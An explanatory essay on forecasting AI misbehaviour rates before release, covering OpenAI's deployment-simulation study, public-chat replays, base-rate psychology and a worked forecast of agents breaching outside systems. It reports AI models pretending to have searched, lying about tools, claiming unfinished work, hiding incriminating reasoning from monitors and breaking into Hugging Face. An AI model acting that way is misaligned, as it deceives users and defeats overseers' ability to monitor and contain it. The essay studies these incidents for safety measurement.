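A difference of 4 between the penalties means that the count was about 55 times as probable under the better forecast (e⁴ ≈ 55), while a difference of 0.8 means it was about twice as probable. Only the difference matters, because each penalty also depends on the number of sessions. In the long run, a forecaster minimises the penalty by stating the true rate.

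Common behaviours dominate a log-likelihood averaged over categories. Forecasting half the true rate lowers the score 100 times as much for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 responses as for one that occurs 3 times. That is the wrong emphasis if the rarer behaviour is much more harmful, so it is better to report both scores for each category.

### How close the predicted rates came

Before comparing rates, Williams and colleagues had to convert the Challenging Prompts results into forecasts for real traffic. For each category, they fitted a line relating the failure rate on the test, *x*, to the rate in production, *q*:

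log(q) = α × log(x) + β

Each line has two unknowns and is based on three earlier models, so the conversion is fragile. The conversion also uses past production rates, which gives Challenging Prompts an advantage that the raw test results lack.

The simulation had the better log-likelihood in 6 of the 9 categories. A sign-flip test on the nine differences gives *p* = 24/512 = 0.0469, because 24 of the 512 possible sign combinations produce an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one.

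About 97% of the net advantage came from three categories: sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In the last two, GPT-5.4 had no failures at all on Challenging Prompts, so the fitted lines gave forecasts close to zero:

| Category | Actual rate per 100,000 | Deployment Simulation | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
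| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last column shows that, across the nine categories, reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have achieved about 95% of the simulation's improvement over Challenging Prompts, without replaying any conversations.

The simulation predicted better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average log-likelihood was slightly worse (*p* = 0.6567). The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. For lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198 incidents per 100,000, much closer to the actual rate of 207 than GPT-5.2's rate of 65 was. For fabricated facts, it forecast 127 when the actual rate was 322, so the previous rate of 268 was a much better predictor.

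OpenAI also reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 over several releases. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 whether the forecast comes from the simulation or simply reuses the previous rates. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but this is also a weak test. Some behaviours are common and others rare in every model, so for GPT-5.4 the previous rates correlate with the actual rates about as well as the simulated rates do (0.87 against 0.88).

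Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. It was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, however, and dividing them this way selects on the outcome, because the previous rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. The comparison supports the more modest claim that replaying conversations can reveal a change that last month's figures can't, but adds error where nothing has changed.

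### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

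To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on openings from its own traffic. That gave them three rates to compare: the original forecast, the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, and the rate in real use. The total error then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay on own openings) × (replay on own openings / actual)

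The first factor measures the effect of users asking for different things, because only the openings differ. The second measures the effect of the surroundings, such as the tools and the software that runs the model, because the model and the mix of requests are the same. The two effects can cancel, so the forecast would look perfect if new requests doubled a rate that the simulated surroundings had halved.

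The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that without this source of error, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from that used for real traffic, and says it has since corrected the problem. Confirming this would require checking a new forecast against real use.

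The small error in forecasts made from openings is encouraging, but it was measured on successive versions of the same chatbot, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the error may not stay small if a model gains substantially new abilities or tools. They also found that rates often varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted its systems during that period. They now think the most recent conversations may be a better source of openings than conversations from the longer periods they used.

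An operator can check the surroundings *before* a release by replaying the old model on its own traffic. GPT-5.2's real rate of harassment was 56.0 per 100,000, but the simulated rate was 37.6, about a third too low. The simulation gave GPT-5.4 a rate of 36.5. If the simulation missed the same share for both models, the forecast should be:

corrected forecast = 56.0 × (36.5 / 37.6) ≈ 54

The actual rate was 63.4, so the correction removes most of the error. Across all nine categories for which the paper gives enough figures, it lowers the median error from about 1.5 to about 1.25. The correction needs testing on another release, because this calculation was done after the results were known and several of the nine forecasts got worse. But it is easy to try, and even if it proves unreliable, a large gap for the old model is a reason to doubt the new model's simulated rate.

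### Simulating an agent's tools

The deployment environment is much harder to simulate for an agent. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems would risk causing the incidents the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. A second copy of GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked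 the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is good evidence of realism, but the team had tuned the simulator to fool this kind of judge, and the simulator and judge used the same underlying model, which may fail to detect patterns in its own output. More importantly, every session could look real while the simulated incident rate was too low, for example if the simulator rarely produced the unusual error message that leads an agent to delete something. A more direct test is to replay the old model in the simulator and compare its simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. The team did this with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI describes the two rates as matching "just about, within error bars".

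A commenter on the forum post suggested that tool errors and files that change without warning sometimes make a model suspect it is being tested, even in real use. If so, simulated traffic may raise less suspicion than real traffic partly because it lacks some of these disruptions. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but the differences are small and nobody in the discussion tested it.

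OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation compares two models on one population, which is a sounder use of a simulation than predicting an absolute rate. The result is weak evidence about customers, whose tasks and permissions may differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

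The halving may overstate the improvement, because the same document reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Suppose the monitor relied on this reasoning and caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. Half as many flags would then mean only a quarter less misbehaviour. These percentages are invented. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved in other tests.

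### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They drew about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Five recent OpenAI models each wrote a new final response, and a grader counted failures in 19 categories.

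The old chats predicted current rates surprisingly well. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was about threefold. Williams and colleagues report an error factor of 2.44 for WildChat, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Individual forecasts could be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

A model's chain of thought helps a grader recognise deception, but outsiders usually can't see it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it, the average error across the categories of misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one of them, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

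The public conversations were much less useful for agent-related behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll identified six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, and reported errors about 37 times larger than in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, because six of the eight misalignment categories are agent-related. If their average error were at least 37, the average over all eight would be at least 28. The two figures must have been calculated differently, and a few extreme ratios may account for the 37. The log-likelihood scores were also significantly worse in these categories, so the evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

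WildChat's content makes such a gap likely. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Conversations this short offer few chances to misuse a tool or abandon a long task. The "real" rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT rather than a dedicated coding agent, so the gap could be wider for agents like the one in the invented fleet.

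Unlike private logs, a public sample lets anyone run competing models on it. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers this way, using 10,000 prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two orders were almost identical. But the judge was an OpenAI model using its own standard of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order. Similar rankings also don't show that either test measures any model's rate correctly.

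An outside forecaster's predictions can be off by a factor of three on average and still be accurate enough for some decisions. If a behaviour would have to be 20 times as common as predicted to justify delaying a product, the forecast is probably good enough for that decision, but it can't support a claim that one version is 30% safer than another.

### Freezing the forecast and the grader

A forecaster who has already seen the outcome can find a reason to prefer whichever method happened to get it right. Williams and colleagues guarded against this by registering their categories, forecasts, measurement period and scoring rules in public. They then revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its results, and later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. They published the scores at each stage:

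| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | better in 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | better in 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release, results unseen | better in 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | better in 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the results | better in 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | better in 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

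Both corrections made the simulation look worse. One fixed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the team had mistyped as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, the previous rate seemed to miss the actual rate of 322 by a factor of more than 4, when it really missed by a factor of 1.2. The earlier versions are public, so readers can see how much the typing error changed the comparison.

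The paper describes the final result against Challenging Prompts as not confirmatory, because the team made the corrections after seeing the results. Only the March forecasts preceded the release, and they did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin. However, with nine categories, the test could detect only a large or very consistent advantage.

The grader also has to stay the same, because changing it between the forecast and the count can create a false trend, just as a new monitor can. OpenAI warns that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with recent ones, because it has since changed its policies, graders and test sets. An operator that improves its grader should therefore regrade the simulated responses with the new version.

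A frozen grader can still be inaccurate. If it misses half of all incidents before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. Williams and colleagues state that their rates describe what the graders count.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour depends on a similar assumption. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind would appear in more than about 1 in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's responses, and their audit found none. At that rate, 700,000 responses would contain about 20 examples, and the calculation depends on the audit never overlooking a kind with at least 10. The evidence for this is a single retrospective case, in which the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

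No independent group appears to have replicated the main study by early October 2026, and none could repeat it exactly without OpenAI's logs, but other operators can run the same kind of test on their own traffic. The release manager of the invented fleet might forecast a rate of 0.1% for the new version's next 50,000 agent sessions, and record the mix of sessions the forecast assumes, the grader and the date of the count. The forecast implies 50 incidents. If it is right and incidents are independent, the count would usually fall between 36 and 64. A count of 100 would mean that the forecast was wrong, and the manager could then replay the new sessions to find out whether the requests or the tools were responsible.

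She may also act on the forecast, which would make it harder to check. If the simulation predicts a jump in deleted databases and she withdraws write access before release, the jump will not happen, and the forecast would look wrong in a simple comparison with the outcome. Her record should therefore state which safeguards the forecast assumes. If she changes the safeguards, she can replay the same openings with the new restrictions and register a second forecast to check against what happens after release.

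## Defending the choice against base-rate neglect and availability

The release manager's record should also explain why she chose that population. Colleagues are likely to question the choice after the next incident, when its details are fresh and the base rate seems irrelevant. Psychologists have studied availability and base-rate neglect since the 1970s, and their experiments show which defences work.

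### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave 171 people the same five short personality sketches and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told 85 of them that the sketches came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other 86 that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Only the stated base rate differed between the two groups.

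Bayes' theorem gives the size of the difference this should make. The odds that a man is an engineer are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for how well the sketch fits engineers rather than lawyers. That factor is the same in both groups and cancels out:

ratio of the two groups' odds = (70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.44

If the first group gives a sketch 50%, the second should give it about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

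The participants understood the base rates. When asked how likely it was that a man they knew nothing about was an engineer, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But one sketch described "Dick", a married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him, which has no bearing on whether he was an engineer. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups. Given a worthless description, participants ignored the base rates they had used correctly without one.

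A flag from a bad monitor could have the same effect. If the invented fleet's monitor flagged sessions at random, a flagged session would have the fleet's incident rate of 0.02%. A reviewer who reads the flag and a paragraph explaining it may still start closer to even odds.

Warning the reviewer that the monitor is unreliable might not help much. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' fields of study from personality sketches. They told one group that such predictions were right about 55% of the time, and another group about 27%. The second group was less confident, but its rankings of the fields were hardly any closer to the base rates.

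### Why a base rate can seem irrelevant

Another well-known problem concerns a cab in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The calculation is the one that Axelsson applied to intrusion alarms:

P(Green | witness says Green) = (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 41%

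Bar-Hillel (1977) gave participants this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, and 36% of them answered 80%, the witness's accuracy. Only about 10% gave an answer near 41%. Changing the colours, the percentages or the order of the information made little difference.

Bar-Hillel thought that people leave out the base rate because they believe they should. She cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic in which participants chose among written arguments about which information mattered. One option correctly explained why both the base rate and the witness mattered, but half the participants chose the argument that only the witness did. Hammerton gave participants a problem without a base rate, and they showed no sign of noticing. A manager who reads that a monitor "detects 75% of incidents and is 99% accurate on the rest" may also fail to notice that she can't work out how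 many flags are real.

Bar-Hillel (1980) explains that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the higher-ranked item dominate. They combine two items only when they seem equally relevant. A base rate seems more relevant if it is specific to the case or appears to describe a cause.

On this account, "0.02% of all sessions had an incident" sounds like background, while "0.8% of agent sessions with write access to a live database had an incident" sounds like a fact about the session at hand. The second rate is often the better starting point. But it would sound just as relevant if write access made no difference to the rate, so the analyst has to check the counts before choosing a population.

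### When ignoring the stated base rate is not a mistake

Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. He wrote that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that the extent depends on the task. The engineer-lawyer study gives him some support, since the difference between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. Koehler also found that people use base rates more when they learn them through experience than when they read them in a problem.

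*Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) had already retested the engineer-lawyer problem with this in mind. Participants' answers came closer to Bayes' theorem when they drew the descriptions at random themselves than when the experimenters only told them the draw was random. Someone who doubts that a description was drawn at random has a reason to give the stated base rate less weight.

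Koehler's other objection, which matters more for incident rates, is that few real decisions come with one agreed base rate, whereas experimenters supply one. The cab problem also leaves the right base rate unclear, because it gives each company's share of the cabs in the city, but the accident happened at night. If the Green company ran half the cabs on the road at night, the right base rate would be 50%, and the probability that the cab was Green would be 80%, so the supposedly fallacious answer would be correct. A participant who answered 80% without thinking about night shifts still reasoned badly, but we can't tell that from the answer alone.

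Several replies appeared with Koehler's article. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) found his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996) faulted him for paying too little attention to the difference between a base rate that people *may* adopt as their probability and one that they *must* adopt. By this distinction, a forecaster may use the fleet's 0.02% for a session about which nothing else is known, but need not keep it after learning that the user wants to tidy up a live database.

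According to *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), real situations may not divide cleanly into a base rate and evidence about the case. In the fleet, write access to a live database can be treated as part of the base rate or as evidence. An analyst can start from the rate for all sessions and raise it for the two features that the similar sessions share, or start from the 3% rate for sessions that already have both. Both methods give 3% if the analyst counts the features only once. Someone who starts from 3% and raises the odds again for the same features will reach about 83%. This error is easy to make when one person chooses the population and another adjusts the forecast, so the written record should list the features already used to define the population.

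### Famous names and causes of death

The availability effect works through memory. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played recordings of 39 names to groups of students. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Students who tried to recall the names remembered about 12 of the more famous ones and 8 of the less famous ones. Of the 99 students who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

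In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. They noted that ease of recall is usually a fair guide to frequency, because common things are easier to remember. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame or a headline, makes an example memorable.

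Incidents are closer to causes of death than to lists of names, because people learn about both mostly from the news. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. These are some of that group's average estimates:

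| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimated deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Beyond this general pattern, they also misjudged particular causes, such as thinking homicide was more common than suicide. The local newspaper, which the researchers read for 184 days, had reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides. Across all the causes, those with more newspaper coverage tended to get higher estimates than the general pattern predicted, with correlations of almost 0.6. That doesn't prove the coverage caused the errors, since films and conversation could favour the same dramatic deaths.

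The first pattern suggests that people may guess too high a rate for a rare AI incident even if nobody has written about it. The first figure people hear can also affect their estimates. Another group in the study started from 1,000 deaths by electrocution instead of 50,000 from motor vehicles, and gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. People in a meeting about the fleet may therefore make a higher forecast if they first hear the 3% for similar sessions than if they first hear 0.02%.

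Lichtenstein and colleagues also told 30 students that publicity and memorable details distort such estimates and asked them to avoid the bias. On 31 pairs of causes, these students did no better than 22 who received no warning. In a second test, the researchers asked people to improve earlier wrong answers. With an explanation of the bias, 53.8% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% without it. A training slide about availability probably won't protect a forecast from the bias, so the forecaster needs a procedure that depends less on memory.

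### Writing the figures as counts

One way to reduce base-rate neglect is to replace probabilities with counts. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) compares ways of presenting the same problem. In one example, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. In counts, 8 of every 1,000 women have cancer and test positive, and 95 test positive but do not have cancer. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or about 8%, have cancer.

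The counts make the calculation easier because they already include the base rate, so readers don't have to remember to multiply by it. Percentages don't have this advantage, even when they describe groups of people, because "80% of women with cancer" doesn't show how few women have cancer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the participant's written working showed a valid method. In their first study, presenting the problem in counts raised the share of such answers from 16% to 46%. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a later review that found a smaller benefit, with correct answers rising from 4% to 24%. Physicians have done better. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of them reached the right answer with counts.

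For the fleet's monitor, the two versions would be:

| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.02% of sessions contain an incident. The monitor flags 75% of those and 0.985% of the others. |
| Counts | Of 1,000,000 sessions, 200 contain an incident. The monitor flags 150 of those and 9,850 others. |

Since three-quarters of people in that review failed even with counts, the report should also state the answer, which is 150 out of 10,000.

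Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe a shortcut for checking such figures. If the event is rare, the detector catches nearly all cases, and most alarms are false, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly the base rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the fleet, this gives 0.02% / 0.985%, or about 2%. The true figure is 1.5%, because the monitor misses a quarter of incidents.

Stating rates as counts helps people combine a base rate with evidence, but it doesn't help them choose the base rate. "60 of 2,000 similar sessions" is as clear as "200 of 1,000,000 sessions", and a planner can misapply either.

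### The outside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) proposed the *outside view* as a remedy for bias in this choice. It starts from what happened in a class of similar cases, whereas the *inside view* predicts from the details of the case.

Their main example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team took eight years to finish.

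The story is a single case, and the expert recalled the statistics from memory, so the availability effect may have skewed them. Still, it illustrates how someone can know a relevant rate and not think to use it until someone else asks. A forecaster can guard against this by computing at least one rate before reading the transcripts of recent incidents.

There is experimental evidence for training people to do so. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues tested a training module in four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It took less than an hour, and one of its lessons was to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the untrained. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and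 0 if it didn't.)

That is a good result for an hour of training, but the module also taught other skills, such as updating forecasts and averaging, so the improvement can't all be attributed to comparison classes. The tournament questions covered topics such as elections and conflicts, for which history often provides plausible comparison classes, while incidents involving a new kind of agent may have no close precedent.

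### When each side has its own class

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, accepted that the outside view works well for cases much like earlier ones, such as students predicting when they will finish an assignment. But he argued that for something new, each side can pick a reference class that supports its conclusion and then refuse to discuss the details because that would be taking the inside view.

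Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a different complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). People had come to use "outside view" for many methods besides reference classes, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting strange conclusions. They then treated the evidence for reference classes as support for all of these methods. He suggested dropping the term and naming the actual method.

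Kokotajlo's advice is easy to follow, and an incident forecast should state the reference class and its count. Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer, but past counts can settle more of these disputes than one might expect. Suppose one of the fleet's customers runs 500 sessions a month, 20 of them to tidy up live databases. The company's sales team applies the fleet's incident rate of 0.02% to all 500 sessions, while a critic applies the 3% rate of similar sessions instead. Over three months, the sales team predicts 0.3 incidents and the critic predicts 45.

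Neither class fits this customer. Applying 3% to the 20 similar sessions each month and 0.014% to the other 480 gives about 2 incidents in three months. If the records for the last quarter contain 2 incidents, the critic's forecast is untenable and the sales team's looks poor. Having each person state how many incidents their class implies ends the argument about which class is "right".

This reply fails when there is no past quarter to check, as with a payment tool that nobody has used. Yudkowsky's objection then stands, and each side has to explain why the systems in its class fail for the same reasons the new tool would. They can also check whether both classes lead to the same safeguard, as with the new customer's range.

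### A denominator chosen to reassure

Most advice about base rates warns against forecasts that are too high, but a company can use the same advice to defend a forecast that is too low. In the fleet, the company could truthfully announce that 99.98% of sessions are free of incidents. But 95% of sessions are chats, and the incident rate for agent sessions is ten times as high.

The reassuring overall rate can also fall because the mix of traffic changes. If chat traffic and its incidents both doubled, the overall rate would fall from 0.02% to about 0.015%, even though the number of incidents would rise from 200 to 300.

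The dilution is worst when the added sessions could not have produced the incident. Suppose the fleet's incidents included 40 deleted databases, all in the 10,000 agent sessions with write access. Dividing by those sessions gives a rate of 0.4%, while dividing by the whole fleet gives 0.004%. The fleet-wide rate is lower only because it counts sessions that couldn't have deleted a database, such as chats without tools, as exposure.

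A broad denominator is still right for some questions. A regulator who wants to compare the total harm from AI products per session of use needs to count all the sessions. A change of denominator between the question and the answer is a sign of misuse, as when a customer asks about agents and the company replies with a rate for its whole traffic. Anyone who objects may be accused of base-rate neglect, but the objection is about which base rate applies, and Koehler argues that this is often open to dispute.

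### A forecast made in September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Suppose that on 15 September a forecaster at an insurer wants to estimate the chance that another laboratory's agents will breach an outside system within three months. "Another laboratory" must mean one with no known breach so far, so that a repeat by the same laboratory doesn't count.

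The following counts are invented to show how the choice of population affects the answer. The forecaster tracks ten laboratories from January to August. One has its first breach in April, another in July, and the other eight have none.

To estimate the chance of a first breach, the forecaster should count only the exposure up to each laboratory's first breach. In laboratory-months, that is 4 for the first laboratory, 7 for the second and 64 for the other eight, or 75 in total. Two first breaches in 75 laboratory-months is a rate of 2.7% a month. Eight laboratories over three months make 24 laboratory-months, in which the forecaster should expect 0.64 first breaches. For rare events, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one is close to:

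P(at least one) ≈ 1 − e^(−expected number)

The next table compares this with two other populations, using the same two breaches.

| Population | Past exposure | Expected exposure in three months | Expected first breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agent runs | 200 million | 150 million | 1.5 | 78% |
| Cyber evaluations with internet access | 2,000 runs | 300 runs | 0.3 | 26% |
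| Laboratory-months | 75 | 24 | 0.64 | 47% |

A broad reference population usually gives reassuring results, but here the forecast from all agent runs is the most alarming because the laboratories expect to use agents much more. Most runs will edit code or fill in spreadsheets, and there is little reason to think that more of these runs will mean more breaches.

Cyber evaluations with internet access are much closer to the cause. But the estimate of 300 future runs assumes that laboratories will restrict internet access after July. If they carried on as before, there would be 750 runs and the chance would be 53%. The population also leaves out breaches during training or ordinary use. The AI Security Institute's figure of 8% of runs would be a poor substitute for the rate because it comes from one evaluation that had gone wrong.

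Laboratory-months are a crude unit, since a small laboratory counts as much as a large one. But an outsider can count them without access to anyone's logs, and they cover every way a breach might happen. They seem the best starting point for this forecaster, who can then adjust for new restrictions. If the restrictions halved the danger, the chance of a breach would be 27%. If the forecaster gives equal weight to that case and to no change, the forecast is about 37%.

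The forecast is very uncertain because it is based on only two breaches. The 95% interval for the monthly rate corresponds to a chance of about 7% to 90%, before any adjustment. An insurer would be wrong to treat 37% as precise, but the figure is still a better basis for a price than a vivid account of the July breach.

### Vividness and detection

After the Hugging Face breach, searches of old logs raised the count of known incidents. Those breaches really happened, so a forecaster who dismissed them as hype would be ignoring data. The increase can look like an availability effect, but that occurs when a vivid event makes people expect more breaches without any new evidence.

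The newly found breaches show that the rate was higher than people had thought, but not that it is rising. Suppose that, in the invented data, the April breach was discovered only in August. Sorted by date of discovery, there are no breaches for six months and then two in July and August. Extrapolating from those two months gives a rate of 10% (2 breaches in about 20 laboratory-months) and a chance of about 91% of another first breach. Sorting the breaches by the date they happened brings the forecast back to 47%.

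Searching also affects the denominator. A laboratory that has never searched its logs can't rule out a breach, so its months shouldn't count as breach-free. If only five of the eight laboratories without a known breach had searched, the exposure would fall from 75 laboratory-months to 51. The rate would rise to 3.9% a month and the chance to 61%, before any adjustment.

The forecaster must also decide in advance how later discoveries will count. A breach from April that someone finds in October does not count as a breach within the three months, though it would be a reason to revise the rate. A breach that happens in November but stays secret until spring would wrongly make the forecast look too high, so the question needs a date by which the breach must be public. A second breach by OpenAI's agents would not count either way.

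In early October 2026, more than two months of the window remain, so it is too soon to score the forecast, but it should still change as time passes. If the first three of the thirteen weeks pass without a qualifying breach, the unadjusted 47% would fall to 39%, only because less time is left.

### A written justification

A forecaster can put the whole defence on one page. For the September forecast, it might read:

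| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Eight laboratories with no known breach, from 15 September to 15 December 2026 |
| Incident | An agent gains access to another organisation's system without permission. The breach happens within the window and is public by 31 January 2027. |
| Reference population | Laboratory-months from January to August 2026, up to each laboratory's first breach: 2 in 75, or 2.7% a month |
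| Reason for choosing it | Outsiders can count it, and it covers breaches in training and ordinary use as well as in evaluations. |
| Rejected: all agent runs | 1 in 100 million runs, which gives 78%. Most runs offer no realistic opportunity for a breach. |
| Rejected: cyber evaluations with internet access | 1 in 1,000 runs, which gives 26%. The result depends on a guess about future access. |
| Date fixed | Population chosen on 10 September, before calculating any of the rates |
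| Features already included | None. Adjusting for restrictions on internet access is therefore not double counting. |
| Forecast | 47% before adjustment, 37% after |
| If the July breach had gone unreported | Same population, lower forecast |

Forecasters should report the reference populations they rejected, the incident rate for each, and the date they made the choice, so that readers can see whether they picked the most convenient one.

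The last row is a check for availability bias. Without news of the July breach, perhaps nobody would have searched the old logs and found the April one. The record would then show no breaches in 80 laboratory-months. With the half-incident correction used earlier for zero counts, the chance of a first breach at any of the ten laboratories would be about 17%. A rise in the forecast from 17% to 47% is reasonable when two real breaches come to light.

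Changing the *population* would be harder to defend. Laboratory-months pass the test, because a forecaster could have chosen them in June. Cyber evaluations with internet access are a doubtful case. A security engineer might have named internet access as a danger long before July, but the idea of counting only cyber evaluations may have come from the incident itself. If so, the forecaster should test that narrower population on breaches after July before relying on it.
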